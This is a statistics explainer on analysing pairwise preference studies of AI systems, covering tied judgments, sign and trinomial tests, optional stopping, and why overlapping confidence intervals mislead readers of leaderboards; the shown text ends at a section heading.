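The total $N$ cancels in the ratio of the margin to its standard error. Extra ties shrink both by the same factor, so they reduce the margin without changing the p-value.

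Statistics notes from the University of Minnesota give an extreme example. In a textbook data set, 21 of 25 differences are positive, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.00046. If a million zero differences are added, the treatment makes no difference in nearly every case, but the p-value stays the same because the test drops zeros, a practice the notes call "honest cheating". If these were comparisons of two AI systems, with the zeros as ties, the winner would lead by 0.0017 percentage points.

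The objection is sound if a reader treats the p-value as a measure of how much the systems differ. But it doesn't show that the sign test is wrong, because 21 wins to 4 losses is still strong evidence about which system experts prefer when they have a preference. *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests* (Dey, Manjourides and Randles, 2019) advises researchers to decide on their question first, then drop ties if they want to know which direction of change is more common, or keep them if they want to know what a typical response is.

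One test for the typical response checks whether more than half of all comparisons would go the same way. In a drug study where 15 patients' heart rates rose, 3 fell and 2 stayed the same, this test gives a p-value of 0.022, while the sign test gives 0.0075. With 12 unchanged patients instead of 2, the p-value from this test rises to 0.57, but the sign test still gives 0.0075.

When ties are allowed, people who say that experts prefer A usually mean that experts choose A more often than B. The sign test is appropriate for that claim, provided that the win margin and the tie rate are reported with it. A test that requires an outright majority is too strict, and A, with 38 wins in 100, could never pass it. That test would be right for the claim that most experts prefer A.

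### Splitting the ties

Market researchers met this problem decades ago, when they asked shoppers to compare two products and some had no preference. Baumgardner and Tatham, of the firm Burke Marketing Research, describe three common treatments. Applied to the invented study, they give very different answers:

| Treatment of the 40 ties | Counts tested | $z$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 38 against 22 | 2.07 | 0.039 |
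| Split them equally | 58 against 42 | 1.60 | 0.11 |
| Split them in proportion to wins and losses | 63.3 against 36.7 | 2.67 | 0.008 |

Splitting the ties equally leaves A's lead at 16, but the binomial test treats the split ties as random wins and losses. It therefore overstates the standard error, just as the binomial formula does for the half-credit win rate. With a tie rate of 40%, the test gives a false positive in about 1% of studies instead of 5%, but it also misses more real differences. If the true probabilities were 0.38 for a win by A, 0.40 for a tie and 0.22 for a win by B, a study of 100 comparisons would detect A's advantage about 54% of the time with ties discarded, but only 32% with ties split equally.

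In *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present*, Hemelrijk (1952) proved that discarding ties always gives a more powerful test than splitting them equally. For a given ratio of wins to losses, the difference in power grows with the tie rate. Tossing a coin for each tie doesn't help, because it only adds noise to the counts.

Splitting the ties in proportion to the decided votes has the opposite fault of overstating the evidence, and Baumgardner and Tatham call it "especially dangerous". The analyst gives A 25.3 of the ties and B 14.7, on the assumption that undecided experts would have voted like decided ones. This keeps the decided win rate at 63.3% but counts 100 observations when only 60 were decided. The value of $z$ rises by a factor of $\sqrt{100/60}$, or 1.29, without any new evidence. If the systems were equally preferred, the analyst would find a significant difference in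 about 13% of studies with 40% ties and in about 38% of studies with 80% ties.

They recommend a test based on all three outcomes, which is almost identical to the test that discards ties. It divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which changes the p-value for A from 0.039 to 0.040. They are uncomfortable with splitting ties equally and write that "we feel uncomfortable giving a consumer a response that we make up".

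The practice of redistributing ties has nevertheless persisted. ASTM, a standards organisation, publishes a guide for companies that want to advertise that people prefer their product to a rival's or like it as much. *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* (Castura, 2018) reports that the editions from 1998 to 2016 redistribute "no preference" answers so that a binomial analysis is possible. A company that follows such a rule should at least check how its result would change if it left out the ties.

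### The trinomial test

Some statisticians think that discarding ties wastes information. Bian, McAleer and Wong (2010), in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties*, propose a test that keeps them. It starts from the lead $d=W-L$ and calculates how likely each possible lead would be among $N$ comparisons if wins and losses were equally likely. With a tie probability of $p_0$,

$$P(W-L=d)=\sum_{k}\frac{N!}{(d+k)!\,k!\,(N-d-2k)!}\left(\frac{1-p_0}{2}\right)^{d+2k}p_0^{\,N-d-2k},$$

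where $k$ is the number of losses. Nobody knows the true $p_0$, so the analyst uses the observed tie rate. Adding up the probabilities of every lead at least as large as the observed one gives a one-sided p-value, and doubling it gives a two-sided one.

Real Statistics' *Trinomial Test* gives an example with 7 wins, 1 loss and 2 ties, for which the test's two-sided p-value is 0.049. The exact sign test gives 0.070 for the same data. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), an AI paper, used the trinomial test to analyse which of two kinds of model participants preferred, because many had no preference.

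Bian and colleagues compared the power of the two tests, both one-sided at the 5% level, in 100,000 simulated studies of ten comparisons each. The rows below show their results for a true win margin of 30 points. The false positive rates come from cases where the true margin was zero.

| Tie rate | Power, sign test | Power, trinomial test | False positives, sign test | False positives, trinomial test |
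|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 20.8% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 17.0% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 18.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% |

The trinomial test clearly detects more differences than the exact sign test, but much of its advantage comes from producing more false positives. Both tests are allowed false positives in up to 5% of studies, and the exact sign test produces them in less than 2.5%.

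The underlying problem is that a small study can produce only a few different p-values. With eight decided comparisons, a 7 to 1 split has an exact p-value of 0.070 and an 8 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.008, with no possible value in between. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the split is 8 to 0, which happens in just 0.8% of such studies when the systems are equal.

Ties help the trinomial test mainly by filling in these gaps. Eight decided comparisons can only produce an even-numbered lead, whereas a study with a variable number of ties can produce a lead of any whole number. Nearly all of the effect comes from the first tie. A result of 7 to 1 has a trinomial p-value of 0.070 with no ties, 0.046 with one, 0.049 with two and 0.052 with a million. If ties were real evidence about which system experts prefer, a million of them should change the p-value more than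 one does.

An analyst can reduce the effect of discreteness without using ties. The mid-p version of the sign test adds half the probability of the observed split to the full probability of more lopsided ones. For a 7 to 1 split, this lowers the two-sided p-value from 0.070 to 0.039, below the trinomial test's 0.049.

In the setting that Bian and colleagues simulated, with ten comparisons and a one-sided test at 5%, the trinomial test detects a preference in two cases where the exact sign test does not: 6 wins, 3 ties and 1 loss, and 4 wins, 6 ties and no losses. The mid-p test, which ignores ties, also detects a preference in both cases. It differs from the trinomial test on only one possible result, 8 wins and 2 losses with no ties, where only the mid-p test is significant.

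Bian and colleagues also claim that their test has substantially higher power in large samples. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the true shares of wins and losses among decided comparisons, $t$ the tie rate, and $z_\alpha$ the value that $z$ must exceed (1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%). Their formulas for power are

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt m\,\Delta-z_\alpha}{\sqrt{1-(1-t)\Delta^2}}\right)\ \text{(trinomial)},\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt m\,\Delta-z_\alpha}{\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}}\right)\ \text{(sign)},$$

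where $\Phi$ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. Only the denominators differ, and the trinomial one is larger. Their theorem says that the trinomial test is at least as powerful if $z_\alpha>\sqrt m\,\Delta$. That condition makes the numerator negative, so it covers only studies with less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference. In better studies, the same formulas favour the sign test. With true probabilities of 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22 and 100 comparisons, they give 66.6% for the trinomial test and 66.9% for the sign test.

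The large-sample trinomial and sign tests have the same power, despite this small gap in the calculated values. Once the observed tie rate replaces the true one, the trinomial test compares $W-L$ with $z_\alpha\sqrt{W+L}$, exactly as the sign test does, so the two tests give the same result on every data set. Matsouaka and Coles prove more generally that the test statistic from all three outcomes equals the one from decided comparisons alone. The power formulas differ because the sign test's formula treats the number of decided comparisons as fixed, when it varies from study to study.

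So the claim about large samples is wrong, and the one about small samples holds only in comparison with the exact sign test. Lee discards ties, arguing that including them cannot make a preference easier to detect. *TextSeal* (2026), which asked annotators to compare watermarked and ordinary AI text, likewise concluded that a trinomial test would not help it tell the two apart. For the invented study, the trinomial p-value is about 0.045, between the exact and mid-p results.

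Clint Coakley and Mark Heise reached a similar conclusion in 1996, when they reviewed many versions of the sign test for data with ties. According to Dey and colleagues, they recommended the large-sample version for two-sided tests. That version depends only on wins and losses. Coakley and Heise also proposed a test that credits a system with two-thirds of each tie. In a later correction with Knut Wittkowski, they noted that this test is biased and that the credit should be one half. With a credit of one half and the correct standard error, the ties cancel and the test becomes the large-sample sign test.

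### A result on the borderline

Discreteness also explains why two reasonable tests disagree about A. With 60 decided comparisons, these are the splits closest to the 5% threshold:

| Wins to losses | Exact sign test | Mid-p | Large-sample $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 to 23 | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 38 to 22 | 0.052 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 39 to 21 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The exact test needs 39 wins, which gives it a false positive rate of 2.7%. The other two need only 38, which gives them a rate of 5.2%.

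The two intervals disagree about A because they correspond to different tests. The Wilson interval excludes 50% whenever the large-sample test is significant at 5%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval excludes 50% whenever the exact test is significant at 5%.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the tests at the 5% significance level in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. It calculated the false positive rates by listing every possible outcome instead of simulating.

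| Test | Average false positive rate | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Large-sample $z$ | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios, although it can when the number of decided comparisons is fixed at 60. That number varies between studies, so cases where the test is slightly too lenient average out with cases where it is too strict. The large-sample $z$ test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by much. To detect a win margin of 25 points with 80% power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average, compared with 43 for mid-p and 42 for $z$.

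Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact test. They also reject the "continuity correction", a common textbook recommendation that subtracts 1 from the lead before dividing. The correction mimics the exact test and gives a p-value of 0.053 for A. Their advice goes too far for a team that must guarantee its false positive rate, because only the exact test does so for every possible number of decided comparisons. For most preference studies, the mid-p test is the better choice. It is also easy to calculate, because the two-sided mid-p value is the exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split. For A, that is $0.0519-0.0123=0.0396$.

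The evidence for A is still unclear. If one expert had called a tie instead of choosing A, the split would be 37 to 22, and all three p-values would be above 0.05 (0.067 for the exact test, 0.052 for mid-p and 0.051 for $z$). If one tie had been a win for A, all three would be below 0.05, at 0.040, 0.030 and 0.030. A conclusion that depends on one expert's judgment of one pair of answers is fragile under any test. The Minnesota notes harshly criticize anyone who sees an important difference between p-values of 0.051 and 0.049.

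### Choosing the method in advance

If a team runs both tests on A and reports only the one that suits it, readers can't tell that the result was borderline. This does only modest damage to the false positive rate, because always picking the more favourable test gives the rate of the more lenient one, about 5%. It does more harm to see which system is ahead and then run a one-sided exact test in its favour. With 60 decided comparisons, 37 wins for either system would then be significant, and that happens in 9.2% of studies of equal systems.

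The analyst can also decide after seeing the data whether "somewhat better" counts as a win, which hurried ratings to exclude, or which question to report as the main result. If experts judged five unrelated qualities and the analyst reported whichever one reached significance, the chance of at least one false positive would be 23%. Ratings of different qualities are usually correlated, which lowers the figure but leaves it well above the 5% for a single test.

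A short plan, written and dated before the ratings arrive, prevents most of this. It should name the test, the interval, the treatment of ties, the rules for excluding ratings and the main question. The main result for A is 0.040 if the plan names the mid-p test and 0.052 if it names the exact test. Either team can still report the other figure as a check.

### Stopping when the interval clears 50%

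More ratings are useful to a team whose exact p-value is 0.052, but an ordinary p-value or confidence interval assumes that the result did not influence when collection stopped. Suppose a team tests after 100 decided comparisons, stops if the result is significant, and otherwise collects another 100 and tests all 200. If the systems are equal, each test has a false positive rate of about 5%, but the chance that at least one of them is significant is about 8%.

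The problem grows with every look, because the observed win rate drifts up and down as ratings arrive, and the team stops only when the drift produces a finding. In a simulation with 100 looks, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, found false positives in 37.6% of studies. The rate can rise further with more looks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated people choosing between political candidates whose features had no effect on the choice. With frequent checks, the conventional test had produced a false positive in over 90% of simulations by 100 million respondents. A test designed for continuous monitoring stayed below 5%.

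Tests of this second kind often use e-values. An e-value is the amount a gambler would now hold after starting with one unit and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, no matter how many bets they make. A team can therefore check after every rating and stop as soon as the e-value reaches 20. The corresponding interval is called a confidence sequence, and its coverage holds at all sample sizes at once.

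This freedom costs power. For a gambler who spreads the stake evenly over all possible decided win rates, the e-value is

$$\frac{2^m}{(m+1)\binom{m}{W}}.$$

A's 38 wins in 60 decided comparisons give an e-value of only 1.3. A would need 42 wins to reach an e-value of 20, compared with 38 or 39 to pass a test planned for 60 decided comparisons. A gambler who guessed A's true win rate well would do better, but no monitoring method can beat the best test for a sample size fixed in advance.

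Teams that don't need to watch the results can fix the number of comparisons and keep to it. Another option is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, such as 20 points wide. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that stopping on precision suits evaluations meant more to describe performance than to test a hypothesis. Stopping on precision is also much safer than stopping when the result is significant, because when win rates are near 50%, the interval's width depends mostly on the number of comparisons and very little on which system is ahead.

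If a team looked at the results before the study ended, it should report how often it looked and what rule it used to decide when to stop. The cleanest fix is to run a new study with a fixed sample size and fresh prompts, and analyse it separately from the first.

### Wording a borderline result

A report on the invented study could read: "Experts preferred A in 38 of 100 comparisons, preferred B in 22, and chose a tie in 40. A's win rate was 16 percentage points higher than B's (95% Bonett–Price interval 0.9 to 30.5). The planned mid-p sign test gave p = 0.040, and the exact test gave p = 0.052. The results favour A, but the evidence is borderline, and the true lead could be negligible or large."

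Reporting that "A significantly outperformed B" would hide how close the result was. Reporting that "there was no difference between A and B" would be worse, because the data fit a 30-point lead for A better than a lead of even a few points for B. Replacing the p-value with the 98% probability of superiority would make the result sound stronger, but both are calculated from the same 38 wins and 22 losses.

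*Judging the Judges* recommends reading its non-significant results as "no evidence of effect at n=400", not as "no effect". Stating the sample size is good practice, but "no evidence" can still be too strong. An exact test of a 38-to-22 split gives a p-value of 0.052, which is some evidence for A, so "inconclusive" is a better description.

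## What do overlapping intervals show?

Suppose a team plots A's share of wins (38%) and B's (22%) from the invented study, each with an error bar. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 29.1% to 47.8% for A and from 15.0% to 31.1% for B. They overlap between 29% and 31%, but the interval for A's win margin, +0.9 to +30.5 points, excludes zero. Many readers would see the overlap and wrongly conclude that the study found no difference.

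Both calculations are correct. Each bar shows how precisely the study measured one share, but a reader who compares the bars wants to know how precisely it measured the difference between them. That depends on how the errors in the two estimates are related. If the estimates have standard errors $a$ and $b$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2-2\rho ab}.$$

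If two estimates have standard errors $a$ and $b$, their 95% Wald intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are at least $1.96(a+b)$ apart. Checking for overlap therefore treats $a+b$ as the standard error of the difference. This is correct only if the correlation $\rho$ between the estimates is $-1$, meaning that whenever chance raises one estimate, it lowers the other in proportion. For any other correlation, $a+b$ is too large, so the check requires too large a gap.

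### Wins and losses from the same comparisons

If nobody can choose a tie, B wins every comparison that A doesn't. A study that overstates A's share by 3 points must understate B's by 3 points, so the correlation between the two estimated shares is −1. Their Wilson intervals are mirror images around 50%, and they separate exactly when A's interval excludes 50%. The overlap check therefore always agrees with the large-sample sign test.

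Ties weaken the link, because extra wins for A can come at the expense of ties instead of B's wins. Suppose the two systems are close to equally preferred, so that each wins a share $p$ of the $N$ comparisons. The overlap check requires a lead of $2z\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ and the large-sample test requires $z\sqrt{2p/N}$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{2z\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{z\sqrt{2p/N}}=\sqrt{2(1-p)}.$$

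With no ties, $p$ is 50% and the ratio is 1. With 40% ties, $p$ is 30% and the check requires a lead 1.18 times as large as necessary. With 80% ties, the ratio is 1.34.

For 100 comparisons with 40 ties, the test is significant when the lead is at least 15.2 points, but the intervals don't separate until the lead is about 18. A's lead of 16 points (38 wins to 22) is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. This is the only lead at which the two methods disagree. At 37 to 23 neither method shows a difference, and at 39 to 21 the test is significant and the intervals separate by less than a tenth of a point.

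With more ties, the overlap check also misses stronger evidence than A's borderline result. If A had 15 wins, 80 ties and 5 losses, the intervals would still overlap, at 9.3% to 23.3% for wins and 2.2% to 11.2% for losses, but even the strict exact sign test would give a p-value of 0.041.

Election polls raise the same problem, with undecided voters and supporters of other candidates corresponding to ties. *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls* (Le, Diop and Al-Emadi, 2013) discusses a Gallup poll of Republican voters from December 2011. Newt Gingrich had 29%, Mitt Romney had 24%, and the reported margin of error was 4 points. Some readers would call the 5-point lead real because it is larger than 4. Others would apply the overlap check, doubling the margin because both shares can be wrong and dismissing the lead because it is smaller than 8.

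Both groups are wrong, because the reported margin is for a single share close to 50%. If that margin is $M$ and the candidates' shares are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the variance formula for the win margin gives a margin of error for the lead of

$$2M\sqrt{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The margin of error for the difference between Gingrich and Romney is 5.8 points, assuming a simple random sample, so the poll didn't settle who was ahead. The margin for a difference is twice the reported margin in a close race where everyone backs one of the two candidates, but equals the reported margin when two close candidates together have only 25% of the vote.

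For polls with more complicated samples, Le and colleagues suggest scoring each respondent +1, 0 or −1, as for the win margin, and using survey software to calculate the standard error of the average score.

### Estimates from two separate studies

Suppose a second team compares another system, E, with B, using 100 new prompts and new experts. E gets 27 wins, 40 ties and 33 losses, a margin of −6 points. The Wald interval is −21.1 to +9.1 points for E's margin and +1.1 to +30.9 points for A's, so the two intervals overlap by 8 points.

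The studies have no prompts or experts in common, so their errors are independent and $\rho$ is zero. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which is smaller than $a+b$, just as the long side of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. A's margin is 22 points higher than E's, and this difference has a standard error of 10.8 points and an interval of +0.8 to +43.2. The p-value is 0.042, so there is some evidence of a difference despite the overlap.

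Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the overlap check with the standard test for independent estimates in large samples. The standard test finds every difference that the overlap check finds, and some others. They advise against using the overlap check for formal testing unless the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better method.

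When the standard errors are equal, the overlap check requires a gap $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, times as large as the standard test requires. If there is no true difference, the intervals separate in only 0.6% of cases, compared with the test's false positive rate of 5%. When the standard test has 80% power to detect a real difference, the overlap check has only 51%. The gap between the two methods is smaller if one study is much more precise than the other. If one standard error is three times the other, the factor falls to 1.26.

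*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule for reading charts. If two independent 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01 (0.006 with equal standard errors in large samples). The intervals can overlap by about half the distance from an estimate to the end of its bar before the p-value rises to 0.05.

Two confidence intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. Ryan and Leadbetter (2002), in *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means*, give an example from a survey of Texas schoolchildren about bicycle helmets. In grades 4 to 6, 67.2% of pupils agreed that students must wear helmets, compared with 41.9% in grades 7 and 8. The interval for the younger pupils started at 59.0% and the one for the older pupils ended at 59.3%, an overlap of 0.3 points, but the p-value for the difference was 0.0099.

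They also calculated how much extra data the overlap check requires. For observed shares of 65% and 40%, the difference is significant with 30 people in each group, but the intervals overlap until each group has more than 57. A team that waited for the intervals to separate would need almost twice as many people, which is expensive if they are medical specialists.

### Two systems against the same baseline

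If E's team had reused A's 100 prompts and B's answers to them, the counts, and therefore the bars on the chart, could be the same as before. But A's and E's results would tend to rise and fall together, because both systems are likely to beat B on prompts it answers badly and lose on prompts it answers well. A sample with many prompts that B answers badly would inflate both margins, and subtracting one margin from the other would remove much of that error.

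To take advantage of this, the analyst has to keep track of what happened on each prompt. The results might look like this:

| | E beats B | E ties with B | E loses to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 22 | 12 | 4 | 38 |
| A ties with B | 4 | 24 | 12 | 40 |
| A loses to B | 1 | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 27 | 40 | 33 | 100 |

A chart of separate intervals shows only the totals. The cells inside the table show that A and E had the same result against B on 63 prompts, A did better on 28, and E did better on 9.

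The analyst scores each system +1, 0 or −1 on every prompt and subtracts E's score from A's. The average difference is still 22 points, but its standard error falls from 10.8 to 6.9 points. The interval narrows from [+0.8, +43.2] to [+8.5, +35.5] points, and the p-value drops from 0.042 to 0.001. In this table $\rho$ is 0.6, so the overlap check requires a gap 2.2 times as large as the paired analysis does. Ryan and Leadbetter rightly call the check "exceedingly conservative" for paired data.

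Pairing is valid only if both systems faced the same items. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a test that alters the code before only one system sees it, so the results don't form pairs. The book also warns that choosing pairs after looking at the outcomes biases the comparison. For metrics with no simple formula, it recommends a bootstrap that resamples each item together with both systems' results.

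Some recent evaluations already work this way. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), which tests whether voice systems respond to how a caller sounds, pairs every comparison on identical items. *OSGuard* (2026) evaluates models that screen the actions of computer-using agents. It reports an interval for each model and paired intervals for the differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy was clearly higher than GPT 5.1's, by 16.6 ± 5.9 points. GPT 5.1's lead of 3.1 ± 6.2 points over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not clear, because the interval includes zero.

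Pairing makes better use of the data, but a paired test can still have too little data to detect a gap. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked whether public leaderboards had enough questions for a paired test to detect the gaps they showed, with 80% power at the 5% level. On one leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairs of models failed this standard. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours failed, and 6 failed when the analysis allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

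If a buyer is choosing between A and E, experts should ideally compare those two systems directly. A did better against B than E did, which usually means A would also beat E, but not always. A might beat B mainly by being more concise, and E might be just as concise as A.

### One interval excludes 50% and another does not

Readers can also go wrong by comparing each bar with a reference line instead of with the other bar. Suppose a third team runs a separate study of 100 comparisons between systems F and B and finds 37 wins, 40 ties and 23 losses for F. F's half-credit win rate is 57%, with a Wald interval of 49.5% to 64.5%. A's is 58%, with an interval of 50.6% to 65.4%. A reader told that experts prefer A to B but have no clear preference between F and B might infer that A is better than F.

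The studies provide almost no evidence of a real difference between A and F. Their half-credit rates differ by 1 point, and the interval for the difference runs from −9.5 to +11.5 points, with a p-value of 0.85. If one expert in F's study had picked F instead of B, the two rates would have been the same.

In 2006 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one need not itself be significant. Researchers can check whether it is by testing the difference directly. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, repeats a related warning from Greenland and colleagues that people may assume an interval that excludes the null value is more precise than one that includes it. But the intervals for A and F are almost equally wide.

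Small samples make the sorting especially arbitrary. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) had nine language models play six video games, with 25 attempts per model at each game. It reports that three models had win rates of at least 50% on several games, with lower limits well above chance, and that the other six did not surpass 50% on any game after accounting for the intervals. With 25 attempts, the Wilson interval starts at 52.4% for 18 wins and 48.4% for 17, so a single attempt can move a model from one group to the other. The leading models may well be better players, but the evidence has to come from the differences between models.

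### How researchers read error bars

Trained researchers make these mistakes too. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia and colleagues invited researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to a website that showed two averages with error bars. Each visitor adjusted the figure until the averages seemed just far enough apart to be significantly different at the 5% level.

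The answers from 473 respondents suggested that even prominent researchers often badly misjudge what error bars imply about significance. Respondents did not distinguish well between confidence intervals and standard error bars, and they did not appreciate how much it matters whether the two averages come from independent groups. The volunteers may not represent all researchers, but they had good reason to be careful, and the task involved only two bars.

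According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), AI labs very often plot one standard error on each side of a result. These bars are about half as long as 95% intervals. When two independent bars of equal length just touch, the p-value is 0.16, so a gap between such bars doesn't establish a difference. Readers need to know what the bars represent before comparing them.

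In *Inference by Eye*, Cumming and Finch (2005) advise readers to look for bars that show the effect of interest directly and to pay attention to the study's design. In a preference study, this effect is the margin, and the design determines whether the errors are opposed, independent or shared.

### Overlap in current AI evaluations

The overlap check is now part of how people read AI leaderboards. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) writes that Chatbot Arena treats models with overlapping confidence intervals as "statistically indistinguishable". Roitman is describing the site's practice rather than recommending it, but does not warn that such models can differ significantly.

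Arena, the organisation that runs the site, now gives each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the lower end of its own. Arena counts two models as tied if their ranges of ranks overlap.

This rule is even stricter than the ordinary overlap check. For example, three models might have intervals of 1,500 to 1,510, 1,480 to 1,502 and 1,470 to 1,485. The top and bottom models' intervals both overlap the middle one's, so the top model's range of ranks is 1 to 2 and the bottom model's is 2 to 3. Both ranges contain rank 2, so the top and bottom models are "tied", although their intervals are 15 points apart.

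*SWE-Duel* (2026), an arena for coding agents, reports that no two neighbours in its ranking are distinguishable at the 95% level and refers to their overlapping intervals. That is probably right, because the neighbours' scores are close relative to their errors. Overlap is a less reliable check for agents further apart. GPT-5.5 in Codex has a score interval of +1.30 to +9.48, and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code has one of −6.91 to +1.33, so the two overlap by 0.03. But in the same 1,000 bootstrap samples, the 95% ranges for their ranks were 1 to 5 and 7 to 9, which don't overlap. Subtracting one agent's score from the other's in each sample would give an interval for the difference without new data.

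The opposite error, claiming a difference too broadly, appears in a study of COALA, a method for training language models on human preferences. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, asked 107 people to choose the best of four answers to educational questions. The answers came from versions of one model trained with COALA and three other methods:

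| Training method | Share of choices | 95% interval reported |
|---|---|---|
| COALA | 39.1% | 29.9% to 48.3% |
| DPO | 28.8% | 20.2% to 37.4% |
| SFT | 16.6% | 9.5% to 23.7% |
| ORPO | 15.5% | 8.7% to 22.3% |

Feng and Pilanci point out that COALA's interval lies entirely above those of SFT and ORPO, and conclude that its share is "statistically distinct from the baselines". They don't mention DPO in this argument, although it is the strongest of the three baselines and its interval overlaps COALA's by more than 7 points.

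The overlap alone is not conclusive, because these are shares from one sample, as in a poll with four candidates. With a sample size of 107, COALA's lead over DPO is 10.3 points, with an interval of −5.2 to +25.8 and a p-value of 0.20. The claim therefore holds for SFT and ORPO but not for DPO. In a second test, on film reviews, COALA had 42.7% and DPO 24.8%, and COALA's interval lay above all the others.

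The sample size is questionable. Each person answered 25 questions in each test, so there were many more than 107 choices, but they were not independent. Results also varied a great deal by question. COALA beat DPO 65.4% to 29.9% on the question of what a sonata is, but lost 30.8% to 39.3% on which work of art is the most valuable. The published intervals don't account for the dependence between choices or the variation between questions, so they could be too wide or too narrow.

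### When the check is safe, and what to plot instead

The check is reliable only when the intervals don't overlap, in which case two valid 95% intervals show a difference that is significant at the 5% level. The standard error of a difference can never exceed $a+b$, whatever the correlation, so a reader doesn't need to know whether the systems shared prompts. *AJ-Bench* (2026), which compares AI judges that can use tools with judges that can't, uses the check this way. For one model on one group of search tasks, the intervals were 66.18 to 70.66 without tools and 74.89 to 76.49 with them, and the paper treats the gap as clear evidence of improvement.

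If the intervals overlap, the reader should calculate the difference before drawing any conclusion, and above all should not infer that the systems are equal.

Comparing more systems also makes a gap between intervals more likely to appear by chance. If five equally good systems are tested on independent samples of the same size, the chance that at least one pair of their 95% intervals does not overlap is below 5%. With six or more systems it is above 5%, so a gap between some pair of intervals on a long leaderboard is weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks.

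Identifying the best system is harder still, because the leader among many systems usually ranks first partly by luck. *The Leaderboard Lottery* simulated data modelled on a public leaderboard and found that the reported winner was the best model at most 58% of the time. It recommends reporting a set of plausible winners instead. On six leaderboard tasks, those sets contained 8 to 35 models.

Some statisticians would rather adjust the intervals so that readers can judge significance by overlap than teach readers not to judge that way. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, intervals at about the 83% level separate exactly when the difference is significant at 5%. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* support this. In a typical case with no true difference, 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time and 84% intervals overlapped 95.4% of the time, close to the 95%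 expected from a 5% test. Corotto, in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, promotes the same idea, which goes back to the statistician John Tukey, and shows how to extend it to several groups, but notes that repeated measurements cause problems for such intervals.

For preference data those problems are serious, because the right level depends on the correlation. The table assumes large samples and equal standard errors:

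| What the bars compare | Correlation | Gap demanded by 95% bars, relative to the test | False positive rate of the overlap check | Level at which the overlap rule works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses, no ties | −1 | 1.00 | 5% | 95% |
| Wins and losses, 40% ties | −0.43 | 1.18 | 2.0% | 90% |
| Wins and losses, 80% ties | −0.11 | 1.34 | 0.9% | 86% |
| Two independent studies | 0 | 1.41 | 0.6% | 83% |
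| Two systems on the same prompts | 0.6 | 2.24 | 0.001% | 62% |

Checking whether 83% bars overlap would be right for independent studies, too lenient for wins and losses from one study, and still too strict for systems that share prompts. Most readers would also assume the bars were 95% intervals.

Plotting the difference itself is simpler. For the invented study, the chart would have a dot at +16 points, a bar from +0.9 to +30.5 and a line at zero. The counts of wins, ties and losses can go beside it, without error bars so that readers don't compare them by eye. If several systems are tested against one baseline, the chart needs a dot and an interval for each difference that the text discusses. Where the prompts are the same, these should be calculated prompt by prompt.

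## When can two systems be called equally good?

System E, from the earlier example of two separate studies, had 27 wins, 40 ties and 33 losses against B. The large-sample sign test gives a p-value of 0.44, but a team that hopes to replace B with E can't conclude from this that the two are equally good. The 95% Bonett–Price interval for E's win margin runs from −21.0 to +9.2 points, so E could be far behind B or somewhat ahead.

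A high p-value can't show that two systems are equal, because it is calculated by assuming that they are. E's observed deficit of 6 points would be less surprising if the true deficit were 10 points than if it were zero. Treating a non-significant result as proof of equality also rewards small studies, which often miss real differences. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing no effect.

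### Two one-sided tests

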